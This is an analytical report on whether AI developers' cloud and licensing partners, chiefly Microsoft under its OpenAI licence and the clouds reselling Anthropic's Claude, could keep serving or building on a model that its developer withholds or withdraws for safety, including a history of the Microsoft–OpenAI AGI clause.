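# Whether a partner's licence or hosting rights could undo an AI developer's pause

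## Ways a partner could keep a withheld model in use

Companies that build large AI models sometimes pause for safety, which means withholding a finished model they consider too dangerous to release, taking a model off sale, or stopping training of the next one.

The developer is often not the only company able to run its model. Few developers own enough data centres to train and run a large model, or have the sales force to reach business customers, so the leading developers have partnered with much larger technology companies. These partners invest in the developer, rent it computing power and resell its models. One of them, Microsoft, also holds a licence to a developer's technology. Whether a partner would keep using a model after a pause depends on what the partner physically has, what its contract allows, and whether it wants to.

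### The two sets of partnerships

OpenAI has worked with Microsoft since 2019. When the two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft also has an unusual IP licence, a contractual right to use OpenAI's protected technology. Microsoft's *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, which summarises changes the companies made in April 2026, says the licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The same changes ended what *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (Bloomberg, 2026) described as Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

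Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has three such partners. Amazon offers Claude through a service called Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Amazon and Google have little say through their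 shares and could not outvote the founders to force a release. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting stock whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners", and the blogger thezvi names Google and Amazon among them in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Three kinds of pause

A withheld model is an existing model that its developer has chosen not to release, or to release only to a few users. A withdrawn model is one that its developer has stopped offering. When a developer stops training or research, there may be no finished model, only a half-trained one and the knowledge of how to continue.

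A model can be running on a partner's service while most of the public still has no access to it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its first Microsoft customers through a Limited Access Program in Foundry. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced this in *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. A developer that changed its mind at that stage would be partly withholding the model and partly withdrawing it.

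A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Jan Karstens, technology chief at the automation company Avantra, says the authorities ordered Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. He says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. This was not a pause in the sense used here, since Anthropic did not choose it for safety, but customers lost access as abruptly as they would have in a pause.

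A partner could keep using a withheld model in several ways despite the developer's pause. It could keep serving the model to paying customers. It could put the model inside its own products, such as an office assistant, where users might not know which model they were using. Or it could develop the model further, by training it for new tasks or using it to build a successor. Serving is the least demanding of these, while further development requires far more skill, computing power and legal permission.

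### What the partner would need

To keep a withheld model in use, a partner needs a copy of the model, a legal right to use it, the computing power and staff to run it, and a reason to go against the developer's wishes.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training to improve the model's output. The weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Using a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and the software that does it is the inference code. Anyone with the weights, the inference code and enough chips can run the model whether or not the developer agrees. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement lists model architecture, weights, inference code and finetuning code as separate items, and a partner could in principle have some without the others. The weights matter most, because inference code is useless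 without them, while good engineers who knew the architecture could probably write replacement inference code.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. It alters the weights, so it requires a copy of them or the cooperation of someone who has one. It costs little compared with the original training, and it can add skills or weaken the refusals the developer trained into the model.

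Most customers never get access to a model's weights. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines and receive answers. Whoever operates those machines can end the access by refusing the requests. Cursor, a coding tool now owned by SpaceX and called Grok Build, nearly lost access to OpenAI's models this way. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying them, with a proposed cutoff of November 12, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI extended the deadline, and the companies reached a new agreement in December, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. If the talks had failed, a customer with API access and no copy of its own could only have switched to another company's models.

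A cloud company that hosts a model falls between an API customer and a company with its own copy. It may have the weights on its own hardware, or it may only pass requests to the developer. Even if the weights are on its hardware, its staff may have no practical way to access them.

A partner could partly get around these obstacles through distillation, which means training a second model to imitate a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, usually imperfectly, without anyone copying the weights. An API customer can technically do this, so developers have reason to care about what happens to outputs as well as models, and the December agreement with SpaceX includes stronger protections on the use of both. Timing matters in a pause because a partner could still use answers it collected before the model was withdrawn,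 but could not distil a model that nobody outside the developer had ever queried.

A licence is exclusive if the owner agrees to give nobody else the same right, and non-exclusive if the owner stays free to license others. Before April 2026 Microsoft had an exclusive licence, which it and OpenAI described in a joint statement as covering "intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". Losing exclusivity did not on its own weaken Microsoft's position in a pause, because exclusivity limits what OpenAI may grant to other companies. Microsoft can still do everything with the technology that it could do before, unless some other term changed. The change could even make a pause harder to maintain, because OpenAI may now grant similar rights to more companies.

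A distribution right is much narrower. It lets a company sell access to a model but not use the technology for other purposes, such as training a successor. On any ordinary reading, it would also cover only models the developer has made available, which excludes a withheld model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have little trouble finding the computing power and staff to keep a withheld model in use. Running models at scale is expensive. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But these three partners rent out this kind of capacity, and they also employ people who build models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June on Microsoft's new freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. By November, the company was releasing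 more models of its own, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026). These staff might not be able to improve on another company's most advanced system, but they could certainly keep one running.

The last requirement, a reason to keep the model in use, is the hardest to judge from outside. The financial incentive differs between the two sets of partnerships. Since April 2026 Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, so it keeps what customers pay, less its own costs. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the clouds that resold Claude in 2025 kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic must also pay for the computing capacity it has committed to buy, even if it doesn't use it, although Sean notes that it pays only as the clouds deliver that capacity.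 A pause at Anthropic would therefore cost its partners their resale fees but leave the larger payments for computing mostly unaffected.

Customers would add to the pressure, especially those who had built the withdrawn model into their work. ITPro reports that Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47 percent said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. Zapier sells automation software and the executives were guessing, but a cloud company would surely hear from such customers within hours.

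However, a partner that defied a developer over safety would damage its own investment, risk a lawsuit, and probably not get the developer's next model. If the withheld model then did harm, the partner would have to explain why it had overruled the people who built it. The partner might also agree with the developer that the model should be withheld.

### One model, three pauses

The developer of an imaginary model, M, has two partners. One is a licensee, on terms roughly like those Microsoft and OpenAI have published, and the other is a host that only resells access.

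| What the developer does | What the licensee has | What the host has | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes M and withholds it | Computing power and staff; a legal right, if the licence reaches unreleased models | Computing power and staff | Whether either partner has a usable copy; whether M falls under the licence; whether either would have reason enough to act |
| Releases M, then withdraws it | Computing power and staff; a legal right until the licence ends; probably the weights and inference code; sales to protect | Computing power and staff; resale fees to protect | Whether the licence makes an exception for safety; whether the host can run M without the developer; whether its right to sell M ends at once |
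| Stops training M halfway | Computing power and staff; perhaps rights to earlier models | Computing power and staff | Whether either partner has the half-trained weights; whether the licensee may use the training methods or continue the training; whether either would want to |

A licensee could most easily undo a pause when the developer withdraws a released model, because the licensee has probably already been running it. Stopping training is harder to undo, since there is no finished model to serve and the partner would have to complete the training itself. If the developer withholds a finished model, the partner's ability to use it anyway depends largely on whether the developer has already delivered the weights. A developer that wants to keep the option of pausing therefore has much more control before it hands over the weights than afterwards.

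### Why the contracts matter to a promise

A developer's promise to pause does not bind a partner that has its own copy of the model and the right to use it, unless their contract or a law extends the pause to the partner. The developer could keep its promise while the same model kept running in another company's data centre.

This also affects whether a developer would pause at all. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work alone, because slowing down does no good unless the whole industry does it. The three clouds are part of that industry, and Anthropic lists them among its competitors. A partner running the paused model would be a stronger reason to doubt that a pause would achieve much than the familiar one of a rival with a different model.

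Outsiders know the main contracts mostly from summaries, which limits any conclusion about a partner's rights. Companies' announcements are first-hand, but they are selective and omit most definitions. In its blog post on the October 2025 terms, for example, OpenAI lists models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, its label for confidential development methods, but excludes model weights from that category. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Microsoft gets no weights for research models and keeps its rights to production models until 2032. That interpretation is sensible, but it rests on a blog post, and a model that OpenAI had finished and then withheld might count as either a research or a production model.

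False statements in securities filings carry legal penalties, which makes the filings more reliable on what they cover, but lawyers write them for investors, who care more about money and risk than about who could run an unreleased model. The filings also change. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in the amended one a week later. Regulators and judges can demand the contracts themselves and then publish the parts relevant to their own questions. Technical documentation can show where a model runs, but not necessarily who may lawfully run it. A partner that went along with a past withdrawal may have had no choice, or it may have had the right to refuse and chosen not to use it.

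## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to April 2026

For six years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that does most work better than people do, from the OpenAI technology Microsoft could use. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The press calls these terms the AGI clause. Of the terms the companies had made public, only this clause let OpenAI take technology away from Microsoft by its own decision. OpenAI might therefore have been able to use it to enforce a pause, depending on details that the companies changed several times before they apparently dropped the clause in April 2026.

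### How the contracts defined AGI

Microsoft (2019) presented its first deal with OpenAI as a joint effort to build AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described OpenAI's mission as making sure the technology "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI could hardly promise AGI both to everyone and to one investor, so it offered Microsoft a licence to technology developed before AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause's wording on OpenAI's website. In July 2019 OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

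OpenAI later stated more bluntly on its website that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's IP licences and other commercial terms, which "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, quoted the website in a footnote to his complaint when he sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. HackerNoon republished the complaint.

The 36-page agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019 became public as an exhibit at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly the same wording as OpenAI's 2018 charter. This definition is a poor trigger for a contract worth billions because it doesn't specify how to count economically valuable work, whether physical jobs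 are included, or by how much the system must outperform humans.

In an undisclosed 2023 agreement, the companies reportedly settled on a financial test for AGI. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, under a cap on their returns. Willison also quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined the board of a successful OpenAI sending its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying goodbye.

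The $100 billion test still requires someone to make a forecast, despite sounding more precise than the 2019 definition, because it concerns what the systems could earn rather than what they have earned. It is also unclear whether the test replaced that definition. The passage from The Information says "only when", which suggests that it did, but TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration of AGI. Futurism, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI could declare "sufficient AGI" based on what its models were capable of earning. If TechRepublic and Futurism are right, OpenAI had two ways of ending Microsoft's rights, one of which had a numerical threshold.

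### What a declaration would have ended

Fortune (2024) reported that, under the early agreements, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would determine when the company had "attained AGI". TechRepublic says the board alone had this authority.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had declared AGI. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial IP rights would have been null and void. Sweezy says Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology immediately. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could have kept using existing models and risked losing only versions developed after the declaration. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* also refers to limits on "future technology".

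The smaller loss fits OpenAI's own wording better. A licence to pre-AGI technology depends on what the technology is, so a chatbot that Microsoft had been running since 2023 would not become AGI just because OpenAI had since built something better.

On that reading, the clause would have done little to help OpenAI withdraw a model it had already released. Suppose OpenAI had released M, the imaginary model from the previous section, and then found it dangerous. Declaring a later system to be AGI would not have affected Microsoft's rights to M. OpenAI could have tried declaring M itself to be AGI, but it would then have had to explain why it had let Microsoft sell M for months under a licence that excluded AGI.

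The clause was much stronger against a finished model that OpenAI had never released. If that model was AGI, it fell outside the licence, and Microsoft had no right to serve it or build on it. This is the strongest argument for calling the clause a safety measure. The model might well have been the most dangerous OpenAI had ever built, and a board with a duty to the nonprofit's mission could have barred Microsoft, which had a duty to its shareholders, from using it. Microsoft might still have had a copy on its servers, since a declaration of AGI would have removed only its legal right to the model.

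Both definitions leave out danger. A model could be good enough at breaking into computer systems to be worth withholding and still be bad at most jobs. OpenAI's board would then have had no AGI to declare, and Microsoft's licence would have continued as before. Under the profit test, to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to argue that a model it refused to sell could earn about $100 billion.

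The clause would not have helped with a decision to stop training. OpenAI could use it to end Microsoft's rights only once it had AGI, but a developer might stop training because it feared that the next system would be AGI. If OpenAI had paused early enough to avoid building AGI, it could not have used the clause.

### The 2025 dispute

Microsoft seems to have accepted the clause because AGI looked so remote. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to Futurism, however, sources told The Wall Street Journal that some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause, which they considered "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that Microsoft agreed because it was so far behind in AI. The two accounts probably describe different executives.

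By 2025 Microsoft had much more to lose, because it had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. The Information says Microsoft's access ran through 2030 unless OpenAI declared AGI. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI's executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare it. The two companies were then in acrimonious negotiations, and Microsoft was fighting to keep its access to OpenAI's future technology.

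Futurism describes one way OpenAI's executives discussed using the clause, which was to release a coding agent more capable than an advanced human programmer and declare it to be AGI. This would have been close to the opposite of a pause, because OpenAI would have been putting a powerful new product on the market. Windows Central describes the purpose as severing ties with Microsoft, which is a commercial motive. OpenAI might still have used the clause for safety, but because the clause could also serve other ends, Microsoft or a judge would have found it harder to take a safety justification at face value.

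Microsoft would also have had a good argument against such a declaration, because a system that excels at programming may still fail at most other kinds of economically valuable work. Futurism says Microsoft could sue, which could lead to a lengthy legal battle.

The board's sole authority to declare AGI was weaker in practice than it sounds, because a long lawsuit would have been a serious problem during a pause. OpenAI would have wanted Microsoft to stop using the model within days, but a court might have taken years to decide what AGI means. The judge might or might not have ordered Microsoft to stop in the meantime, and might also have agreed with the executives who thought the clause was unenforceable.

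### The expert panel of October 2025

In September 2025, the companies signed a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership (Microsoft, 2025). It left the terms to a later agreement, which followed on October 28. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company, a change that Fortune says took nearly a year to negotiate. Microsoft agreed to support the change and wanted protection against a declaration of AGI in return.

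Under the revised terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Even a verified declaration could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights to a released model before the end of 2032. A model meant only for internal use or research was a possible exception, because it might count as research IP, and Microsoft's rights to research IP would end once the panel verified AGI.

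OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, how long they would have, or what definition of AGI they would apply. According to the announcement, OpenAI starts the process by declaring AGI, and the panel then checks that declaration. Neither Microsoft nor the panel appears able to start it.

Once the panel was added, OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI alone, and the outside experts would need time to test a system, which was a drawback if the aim was to act fast. However, Microsoft would have found it much harder to dismiss a verified declaration as a negotiating tactic, and the panel's agreement would have helped OpenAI a great deal if it ever built AGI and had to convince a court that it had.

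The panel's job would have been difficult under any rules. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the term. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would "define what that means" when they got there. It was unclear whether even OpenAI would consider such a researcher AGI.

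The October terms do mention safety once, where Microsoft's rights include post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, or what happens if Microsoft's guardrails are inadequate. If the full contract specifies both, the phrase could do more for safety than the AGI clause did, because OpenAI could object to how Microsoft was using a model without having to prove anything about how much the model could earn. If the contract is as vague as the announcement, Microsoft could satisfy it with whatever precautions it would have taken anyway. Either way, the phrase covers only post-AGI models, so it wouldn't apply to a dangerous but less capable model.

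### From the February statement to the April amendment

The clause was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI was announcing new funding and new partners. One partner was Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). On February 27, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that none of this changed the October terms, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026).

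The last contractual definition of AGI may never have appeared in public. The trial exhibit shows what the companies agreed in 2019, and The Information's reporting covers the 2023 agreement, but neither establishes which definition the panel would have applied in 2026.

Two months later the companies amended their agreement again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the existing contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

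After October 2025, AGI still affected several terms besides the rights to models and products. Microsoft's April 27, 2026 post on the amendment covers only some of them.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, and of Azure as the cloud for OpenAI's API | Lasts until AGI | The licence becomes non-exclusive, and OpenAI may use any cloud |
| Revenue share | Lasts until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying |
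| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds for models Microsoft develops towards AGI using OpenAI's IP | Apply before a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

The April post does not mention AGI. The main evidence that the clause has ended is a phrase describing OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the clause has ended, "as far as I can tell", and Foley draws the same conclusion in a parenthesis. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. Neither Willison nor Foley cites a filing or company statement explicitly confirming that the clause has ended, and neither company appears to have made one.

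The Decoder reports more definitely that the clause is gone and that Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 however far the technology advances. The April post mentions technology progress only in relation to the revenue share, so The Decoder is applying the phrase to the licence as well. That reading is reasonable, because the licence already covered post-AGI models under the October terms and the April post keeps the same end date.

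Microsoft has lost its exclusivity and OpenAI pays its share whether or not OpenAI builds AGI, so a declaration of AGI would very likely no longer affect either of these commercial terms.

The AGI clause may still apply to research IP. The April document amends an existing agreement, and terms that an amendment leaves alone normally stay in force. A verified declaration of AGI could therefore still end Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. But the companies may equally have removed that condition without mentioning it in a short blog post. Nobody outside the companies can tell without seeing the contract.

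The same uncertainty applies to the compute thresholds. According to TechRepublic, the old contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own with OpenAI's research. The October terms allowed this, subject to thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. As published, the thresholds apply only before AGI is declared, so OpenAI would apparently have loosened a limit on Microsoft by declaring AGI, which would be odd for a safety measure.

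### What OpenAI lost, and when

In April 2026, OpenAI gave up one source of power over Microsoft. Until then, it could have declared AGI and, if the panel agreed, ended both Microsoft's exclusivity and its own revenue-share payments, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20 percent. With that much at stake, Microsoft might have agreed to a request to keep a model off sale, even if the contract didn't require it to. Since April, OpenAI has had to rely on other kinds of pressure.

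But the threat was about money, and carrying it out would have done little to stop Microsoft using a released model, because Microsoft would have kept its right to that model through 2032, whether or not the right was exclusive. Sweezy says the October deal had already dealt with Microsoft's risk of losing OpenAI's technology, and the published terms support this for released models and products. The April amendment removed the clause's use in bargaining, but the clause had already stopped affecting Microsoft's rights to those models and products.

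In October 2025, OpenAI gave up the part of the clause that matters for a pause, the rule that Microsoft's licence excluded any AGI, even an unreleased one. This loss was narrower than the clause's reputation suggests, because OpenAI had never had a comparable power over models that were dangerous but not AGI, and it would have struggled to use the clause against models Microsoft was already selling.

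If OpenAI built AGI now and withheld it, the published terms would give Microsoft a right to use it through 2032, with guardrails of some kind, unless the system counted as research IP. Microsoft's right could then end sooner, and a declaration of AGI might still end it.

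## What Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models covers

Outsiders know Microsoft's current licence from a few bullet points in the companies' announcements, remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, and some lines in Microsoft's annual report. These sources make it fairly clear that Microsoft may keep using a model OpenAI has released, probably until the end of 2032, but much less clear whether it may use one that OpenAI has finished and withheld.

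### The published terms

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use within products like Copilot, its AI assistant. The contract then ran through 2030, and the October 2025 terms allow two more years.

Microsoft's April 2026 post keeps the 2032 end date and changes the terms on exclusivity, payments and clouds. It does not mention research IP, the compute thresholds, post-AGI models, their safety guardrails, or the weights and code to which Microsoft kept its rights in October. It also omits two smaller October terms, which excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from the licence and let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI.

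The missing terms are probably still in force, and Microsoft still seems to treat the October contract as the main one. Three months after the amendment, the accounting notes in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, named only that contract as the "new definitive agreement" with OpenAI.

Under one of April's new terms, OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. The exception makes little sense if read literally, because a company that cannot do something cannot choose whether to do it. Foley reads this as "unable or unwilling", and eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) also replaces the "and" with an "or".

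On either reading, the term sets the order in which clouds get a model but does not oblige OpenAI to release one, so OpenAI could withhold a model from every cloud without breaching it. A pause that applied only to some clouds would be harder to reconcile with the term. If OpenAI thought Microsoft's safeguards were too weak and released the imaginary model M only on Amazon's cloud, Microsoft could fairly complain that M had not shipped first on Azure. The term also suggests that Microsoft receives a released model at least as early as any other cloud company, so OpenAI would have little time to reconsider a release before Microsoft had the model.

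It is less clear what Microsoft may do with a model it has. The January 2025 announcement refers to use "within our products", and the annual report to rights "for integration into our products". If those phrases state a limit, Microsoft could keep a model that OpenAI had withdrawn inside Copilot or GitHub, its platform for programmers, but would need some other right to sell developers direct access through Foundry. But the phrases may only describe the main use. The October terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, subject to compute thresholds, which goes well beyond putting a finished model into a product.

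The end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments also made the licence royalty-free, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). A licensor can often end a licence if the licensee stops paying, but OpenAI has presumably lost that option because Microsoft no longer owes royalties.

### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The companies attached a condition about guardrails to post-AGI models but did not define it. How much the condition would help OpenAI in a pause depends on what kind of guardrails they meant.

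If the safeguards are technical, such as filters that block dangerous requests, Microsoft could install them and serve the model even if OpenAI still thought it should not be released. OpenAI might have something close to a veto if the safeguards are procedural, such as a joint safety review before each release.

The companies also didn't specify who has to supply the guardrails. If OpenAI must build them before it hands over a model, it could hold back a model that it doesn't yet know how to make safe. If Microsoft must build them, OpenAI could object to the result only after Microsoft already had the model.

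The guardrail condition covers only post-AGI models. Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that he did not expect AGI, "as defined, at least by us in our contract", any time soon, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If he is right, the condition would not apply to any model in the near future.

The April amendment may have weakened the phrase further. If the companies removed the AGI clause, as most press accounts assume, then "post-AGI" no longer refers to any distinct group of models, and the guardrail condition may no longer apply. The full contract could instead contain a safety condition for all models, which somebody shortened for a blog post. That would help OpenAI far more, but nothing in the published wording suggests it.

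### Research IP

If Nadella is right about AGI, Microsoft's rights to research IP (OpenAI's confidential development methods) last through 2030 under the October terms, two years less than its rights to models.

OpenAI's only example of research IP is models "intended for internal deployment or research only". The next sentence of the announcement excludes model weights, architecture, inference code, fine-tuning code and data centre technology from research IP, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

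The example of internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions. A model is not a method, and it consists mostly of an architecture and weights, both of which are on the list. The words "Beyond that", which join the two sentences, could mean "apart from that". On that reading, internal-only models would be an exception to the list, so their weights would count as research IP while all other weights would not.

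"Beyond that" could also mean "in addition". The list would then apply to every model, including internal ones, so Microsoft would keep its rights to an internal model's weights through 2032, and only the methods behind the model would be research IP. This reading is less likely, because the methods are research IP anyway and the example of internal models would add almost nothing.

OpenAI's announcement has a comma after "Beyond that", but the copy on Microsoft's blog doesn't. This difference doesn't settle the matter. The missing comma is probably a typo, since the sentence has no subject without it, and a court would look at the contract rather than either blog.

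Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research IP, so it may have access to a model even if that model counts as research IP. Fortune concludes that Microsoft gets no weights for research models. This requires a further assumption, perhaps that Microsoft may learn OpenAI's methods but may not run the models OpenAI keeps for itself. The announcement contains no such restriction, though one is plausible, since a company that builds a model for its own researchers is unlikely to expect an investor to sell it.

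The April amendment may also have changed or ended these research rights. Two days later, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" through 2032. This makes it a little less likely that Microsoft had just given up a whole category of rights, although he may have been thinking only of models. The annual report refers to rights to OpenAI's IP "including models and infrastructure", so those rights may or may not extend to research.

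### Three readings of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it. Microsoft's right to use it depends on which part of the licence, if any, covers a model shelved before release.

Microsoft could argue that its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 covers GPT-6.1 Astra because Astra is a model. Neither the October terms nor the April post limits the licence to released models. The companies list "models" separately from "products". If they had meant only what OpenAI sells, "products" would have covered nearly all of it. They would also have had little reason to single out internal-only models as research IP unless "models" might otherwise have included them.

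OpenAI could reply that GPT-6.1 Astra became an internal model, and therefore research IP, when the company shelved the release. That argument depends on what "intended" means in the contract, because OpenAI intended the model for the public until shortly before the planned release. If the contract classes a model by the purpose for which OpenAI built it, GPT-6.1 Astra was never research IP. If the contract goes by OpenAI's current plans, OpenAI could reclassify any unreleased model just by shelving it, and Microsoft's lawyers are unlikely to have agreed to that.

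Winning that argument might gain OpenAI very little. Microsoft would still have rights to the model through 2030, unless research rights don't include running a model or the April amendment ended those rights. Four more years is long enough to defeat most pauses, and a model from 2026 will probably be of little commercial interest by 2030.

OpenAI would do better to argue that Microsoft's rights begin only when OpenAI releases or delivers a model. This fits what Microsoft told customers when GPT-5 came out, that it was committed to offering OpenAI's latest models in Copilot "within 30 days of release". The Azure-first term likewise concerns products that OpenAI ships. However, the 30-day commitment is a promise to customers about when they can expect a new model, and Microsoft's rights to that model may begin long before then.

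| Status of GPT-6.1 Astra | Microsoft's right to use it | Contract wording that would settle the point |
|---|---|---|
| A model under the main licence | Through 2032 | A definition of "models" that includes unreleased ones |
| Research IP | At most through 2030, if the right survived April and includes running the model | A rule on when to judge what OpenAI "intended", and who judges it |
| Outside the licence until release or delivery | None so far | A grant limited to models OpenAI has "released", "delivered" or "made commercially available" |

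The companies' announcements favour Microsoft's argument, mainly because OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra for release and the companies wrote "models" rather than "released models". But this is weak evidence, because software licences often define what they cover by what the owner has delivered, and a blog post would very likely leave that definition out. If the licence has such a definition, Microsoft has no right to the model.

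The answer could also change once OpenAI delivers a model to Microsoft. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, so Microsoft might need a copy of a new model before launch to prepare. If OpenAI had already delivered GPT-6.1 Astra for that purpose, a rule based on delivery would favour Microsoft, but one based on release would still favour OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI must hand a model over

Even a clear right to GPT-6.1 Astra would not give Microsoft the weights. OpenAI would have to deliver them only if it had separately promised to, and without them Microsoft could not run the model.

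Neither the October terms nor the April post sets a delivery date for models or names an event that obliges OpenAI to deliver them. They also don't specify whether OpenAI has to deliver weights or could meet its obligations by running the models on its own machines and answering Microsoft's requests. The October list of technical items comes closest to an answer, since Microsoft "retains" its rights to weights and inference code. A right to weights would be odd if Microsoft never received any, so the contract very likely provides for delivery of at least some models, though it could still leave the timing to OpenAI.

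In their February 2026 joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI described an "exclusive license and access" to IP across OpenAI's models and products. This is slightly stronger than a licence alone, because access suggests more than permission. The April post refers only to a licence, but Nadella used the word "access" again that month, when he spoke of rights "that we will have access to all the way to '32". Access could mean a copy of the weights or a connection to OpenAI's servers, and it could begin when training ends or on the day of release.

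The published terms also contain no provision on whether OpenAI may refuse, delay or revoke a model on safety grounds, apart from whatever the guardrail phrase allows. Whether this gap benefits OpenAI or Microsoft depends on who already has the model.

If OpenAI withholds a finished but undelivered model, the lack of explicit terms mostly helps OpenAI, because Microsoft would have to identify a promise that OpenAI had broken. American courts generally expect the parties to a contract to act in good faith, so OpenAI probably could not accept Microsoft's money and then deliver nothing until 2032. Withholding one model, with test results to explain why, would be much easier to defend. Delaying delivery would be easier still, because without a deadline OpenAI would never have to refuse outright.

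To stop Microsoft from serving a model it already has, OpenAI would need a clause that let it end the licence early, or at least suspend it for that model. A licence "through 2032" does not sound like one that OpenAI can cancel at will. A contract of this size almost certainly allows OpenAI to end it after a serious breach, but serving a licensed model against OpenAI's wishes would be a breach only if some other term forbade it.

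The full contract may contain a safety exception. The October terms mention guardrails, so lawyers on both sides had reason to consider one. But if OpenAI has a general right to recall dangerous models, it is odd that the companies advertised guardrails only for models that might not exist for years.

### What Microsoft has told investors and customers

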